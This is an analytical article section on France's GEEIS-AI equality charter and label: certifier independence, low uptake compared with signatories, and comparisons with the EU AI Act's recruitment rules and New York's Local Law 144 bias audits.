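Companies can choose TÜV Rheinland instead of Bureau Veritas, but it isn't a complete outsider. TÜV Rheinland (2025) reported that it had signed the charter on 10 February 2025, about two weeks before it announced its GEEIS audits. Lunghi said she was delighted that "our certifier" had signed. The signature means that the firm publicly supports the project whose label it awards, though signing a text against discrimination hardly makes an auditor biased.

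Money may matter more, because the company under audit chooses and pays the certifier, and a certifier known for strictness could lose clients to the other one. This problem is common in commercial certification. TÜV Rheinland also offers to help clients develop their equality policies, and would be judging its own advice if it then certified the same client. It does not explain in its description of the services how it keeps the two separate.

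Publishing the criteria would largely answer these concerns, because readers could judge how demanding the audit was, whatever the ties between the parties. A short public report on each audit would also help, particularly if it listed the systems the auditors examined and the problems they found.

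## Adoption, and comparison with legal duties

Far more organisations have signed the charter than are known to have passed the label's audit. In a press release, Arborus (2025) reported that more than 140 companies, NGOs and universities had signed by February 2025, but it named only two holders of the GEEIS-AI label, Orange and France's central bank, the Banque de France.

| Date | Signatories | Known label holders |
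|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 7 | None (the label did not exist yet) |
| April 2021 | About 100 | 1 |
| February 2025 | More than 140 | 2 |

The charter gained more than 90 signatories in its first year but only about 40 in the nearly four years after that. Interest in AI grew sharply over the same period, so the slowdown probably has more to do with how actively Arborus and Orange recruited signatories than with interest in the subject.

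At the first anniversary, Élisabeth Moreno, then minister for gender equality, said Arborus had made the charter and the label "a reference" in one year, according to ActuIA. Orange was the only known label holder at the time. By August 2026, Arborus had named no holder after the Banque de France in its news items about the label, though a company could have passed the audit without an announcement.

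It is also unclear whether Orange's own label is still valid. If it lasted four years from December 2020, Orange had to renew it by the end of 2024. The 2025 press release describes Orange as one of two pioneers that have obtained the label but does not mention a renewal.

### The 2025 and 2026 events

Arborus used the Paris AI summit in February 2025 to promote the charter and the label. On 10 February the labour minister, Astrid Panosyan-Bouvet, handed the GEEIS-AI trophy to Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the Banque de France. The next day the bank held a round table on the label with Arborus and Orange. The Banque de France (2025) said the trophy recognised its long-standing commitment to responsible AI. Its announcement did not include the date of the audit, the systems audited or any results.

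Arborus also planned for the latest signatories to sign the charter at the summit. They included the water company Saur, the housing group Batigère and a research centre at the University of Milan. This may explain why Orange now writes in *Transparency at every step* that it signed the charter "in 2025", five years after it actually did.

According to Arborus, the French government designated the charter and the label as "deliverables" (*livrables*) of the summit. The Banque de France did not mention this status in its announcement, and Arborus' press release reads like a draft, with a row of dots in place of the name of the event's patron. The claim therefore depends on Arborus' account. The minister's presence shows political support, but not that officials had reviewed the audit criteria.

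A year later, on 11 February 2026, the French labour ministry held a follow-up conference on AI and work. The programme, Ministères Sociaux's *L’IA & le monde du travail* (2026), lists Lunghi and Yan Pataki, the human resources director of Sodexo France, as speakers on gender equality and AI. EDF, another of the first signatories, had a speaker in the session on responsible AI. Arborus therefore still had access to ministers and large employers, although the programme mentions neither the charter nor the label.

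### Why so few organisations have the label

Arborus and Orange call the charter "an initial step" towards the label, but the charter has about 70 signatories for every known label holder. In their announcements, they give no reason for this gap, so the explanations below are inferences.

The simplest explanation is that signing the charter takes far less effort than preparing for an audit. A signatory may feel that it has already got most of the publicity it wanted.

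Many signatories also have little for an auditor to examine. ActuIA named 30 of the first 100 or so signatories, and only seven of those 30 were large groups. An association with five employees probably doesn't use AI to hire people, which is the kind of use the label covers.

This explanation doesn't fit the other large groups that signed at the launch. They have big human resources departments and already knew GEEIS, so they should have been the easiest to persuade, but nearly five years later Arborus did not name any of them as a GEEIS-AI holder. Perhaps they thought their ordinary GEEIS audits now covered AI well enough, or saw little benefit in a label that few customers or job applicants had heard of. Some may have worried about what an audit would find.

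Companies also had other labels to choose from. At the economy ministry's meeting on AI labels, Arborus learned that France has more AI labels than any other European country. Orange co-founded one of them, Positive AI, with L'Oréal and others. Positive AI assesses a company's governance and its AI systems for fairness, transparency and human control, and is not limited to human resources.

Two other certifications are broader still, and both deal mainly with processes. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation, including responsibilities and risks. The LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, certifies the processes a company uses to design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI. GEEIS-AI has the advantage of focusing on equality, but a company that wants one certificate for all its AI has good reasons to choose a different one.

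### No measured effect

No one appears to have published a measurement of how the charter or the label has affected hiring or the output of any AI system. The announcements by Arborus, Orange and the Banque de France describe commitments and awards, not changes in results.

A label holder could provide useful evidence at fairly low expense by publishing selection rates from before and after the audit. Suppose a hiring tool selected 20% of women and 30% of men before the audit, and 27% of women and 30% of men a year later. These figures would show that the impact ratio had risen from 0.67 to 0.9, though not that the audit caused the improvement, since the applicants or the software might also have changed.

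Comparing signatories with other companies would be less informative, because companies that had already been through GEEIS audits might have had better results than their competitors even without the charter. A fair comparison would need figures from before each company signed.

### The AI Act's rules on recruitment

The EU's AI Act makes some of the charter's promises legal duties. It classes AI as high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III. Those uses include filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, making decisions on promotion and dismissal, and monitoring workers' performance.

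Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every human resources tool is high-risk. For example, a program that only puts CVs into a standard format might be exempt. To treat a system as exempt, the provider, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market, has to document its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to the authorities if they ask.

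Providers have most of the duties for high-risk systems. Their training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people concerned, which goes further than the charter's commitment on data quality. They must look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. They must also design each system so that a person can oversee it and override its output.

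An employer that uses someone else's system is a deployer. It must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and tell workers and candidates about the system. An employer that builds its own hiring tool also has the provider's duties.

These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The EU's reasons included delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

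If a provider puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using an older, unchanged tool for years without these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The amendment made two other changes that relate to the charter's commitments. The first weakened the duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", and now have to take measures to support its development. The new duty is close to the charter's commitment on training.

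The second change makes it easier to test for bias. Data on ethnic origin, health and some other characteristics is specially protected by law, which can make it hard for a company to check whether its system disadvantages people on those grounds. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, where using the data is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place. A signatory that wants to evaluate "all forms of discrimination" now has a clearer legal basis for doing so.

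The GEEIS-AI label does not count as proof that a system complies with the EU AI Act. A company gets a presumption of conformity by following harmonised European standards published in the EU's Official Journal, and GEEIS-AI isn't one of them. Even the codes of practice drawn up under the act do not confer this presumption. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can currently require assessment by an outside body. Providers of recruitment software assess their own conformity, so a certifier's visit would not replace an official inspection.

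This makes the AI Act weaker than the label in one respect, since the label requires an outside auditor. But the act carries penalties, and national bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a company's compliance documents through the supervising authority when they need them for their work. Orange and the Banque de France have no comparable duty to show anyone their GEEIS-AI audit reports.

A label holder could still reuse its training records, supplier contracts and test results to prepare for the AI Act. How much work this saves depends on what the auditors asked for. The act also does not set a minimum impact ratio or require companies to publish their ratios, so a job applicant in Paris may learn little about a tool's results even after 2027.

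### New York's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

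Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

*Null Compliance* (2024) is an early study of how employers responded. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, most of them from a list of companies that had hired the university's graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites, as an applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask about anything they had missed.

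Only 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. It covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same program and only one would need an audit, depending on how they described their hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation,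 in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

The published ratios probably give too favourable a picture of the tools that New York employers use. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that threshold. Some auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

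Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The review covered only companies that had published something, so it could not identify employers that had ignored the law completely. The Comptroller's staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

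The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The department declined to look into why it received so few complaints.

New York's experience suggests that publishing impact ratios is useful but easy to avoid when employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. A voluntary label is even easier to avoid, because a company that expects a bad result can choose not to apply. But a job applicant who finds a New York audit report can at least see how often a tool selected women compared with men. Neither Orange nor the Banque de France disclosed this when it announced its label.

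Other American states have taken different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Connecticut's new rules, which start in October 2027, require employers to notify people about these tools but do not require a bias audit. Courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing "and similar efforts" in discrimination cases. A management audit like the one for GEEIS-AI might count as a similar effort, but an employer would have a stronger case with test results from the tool that rejected the applicant.
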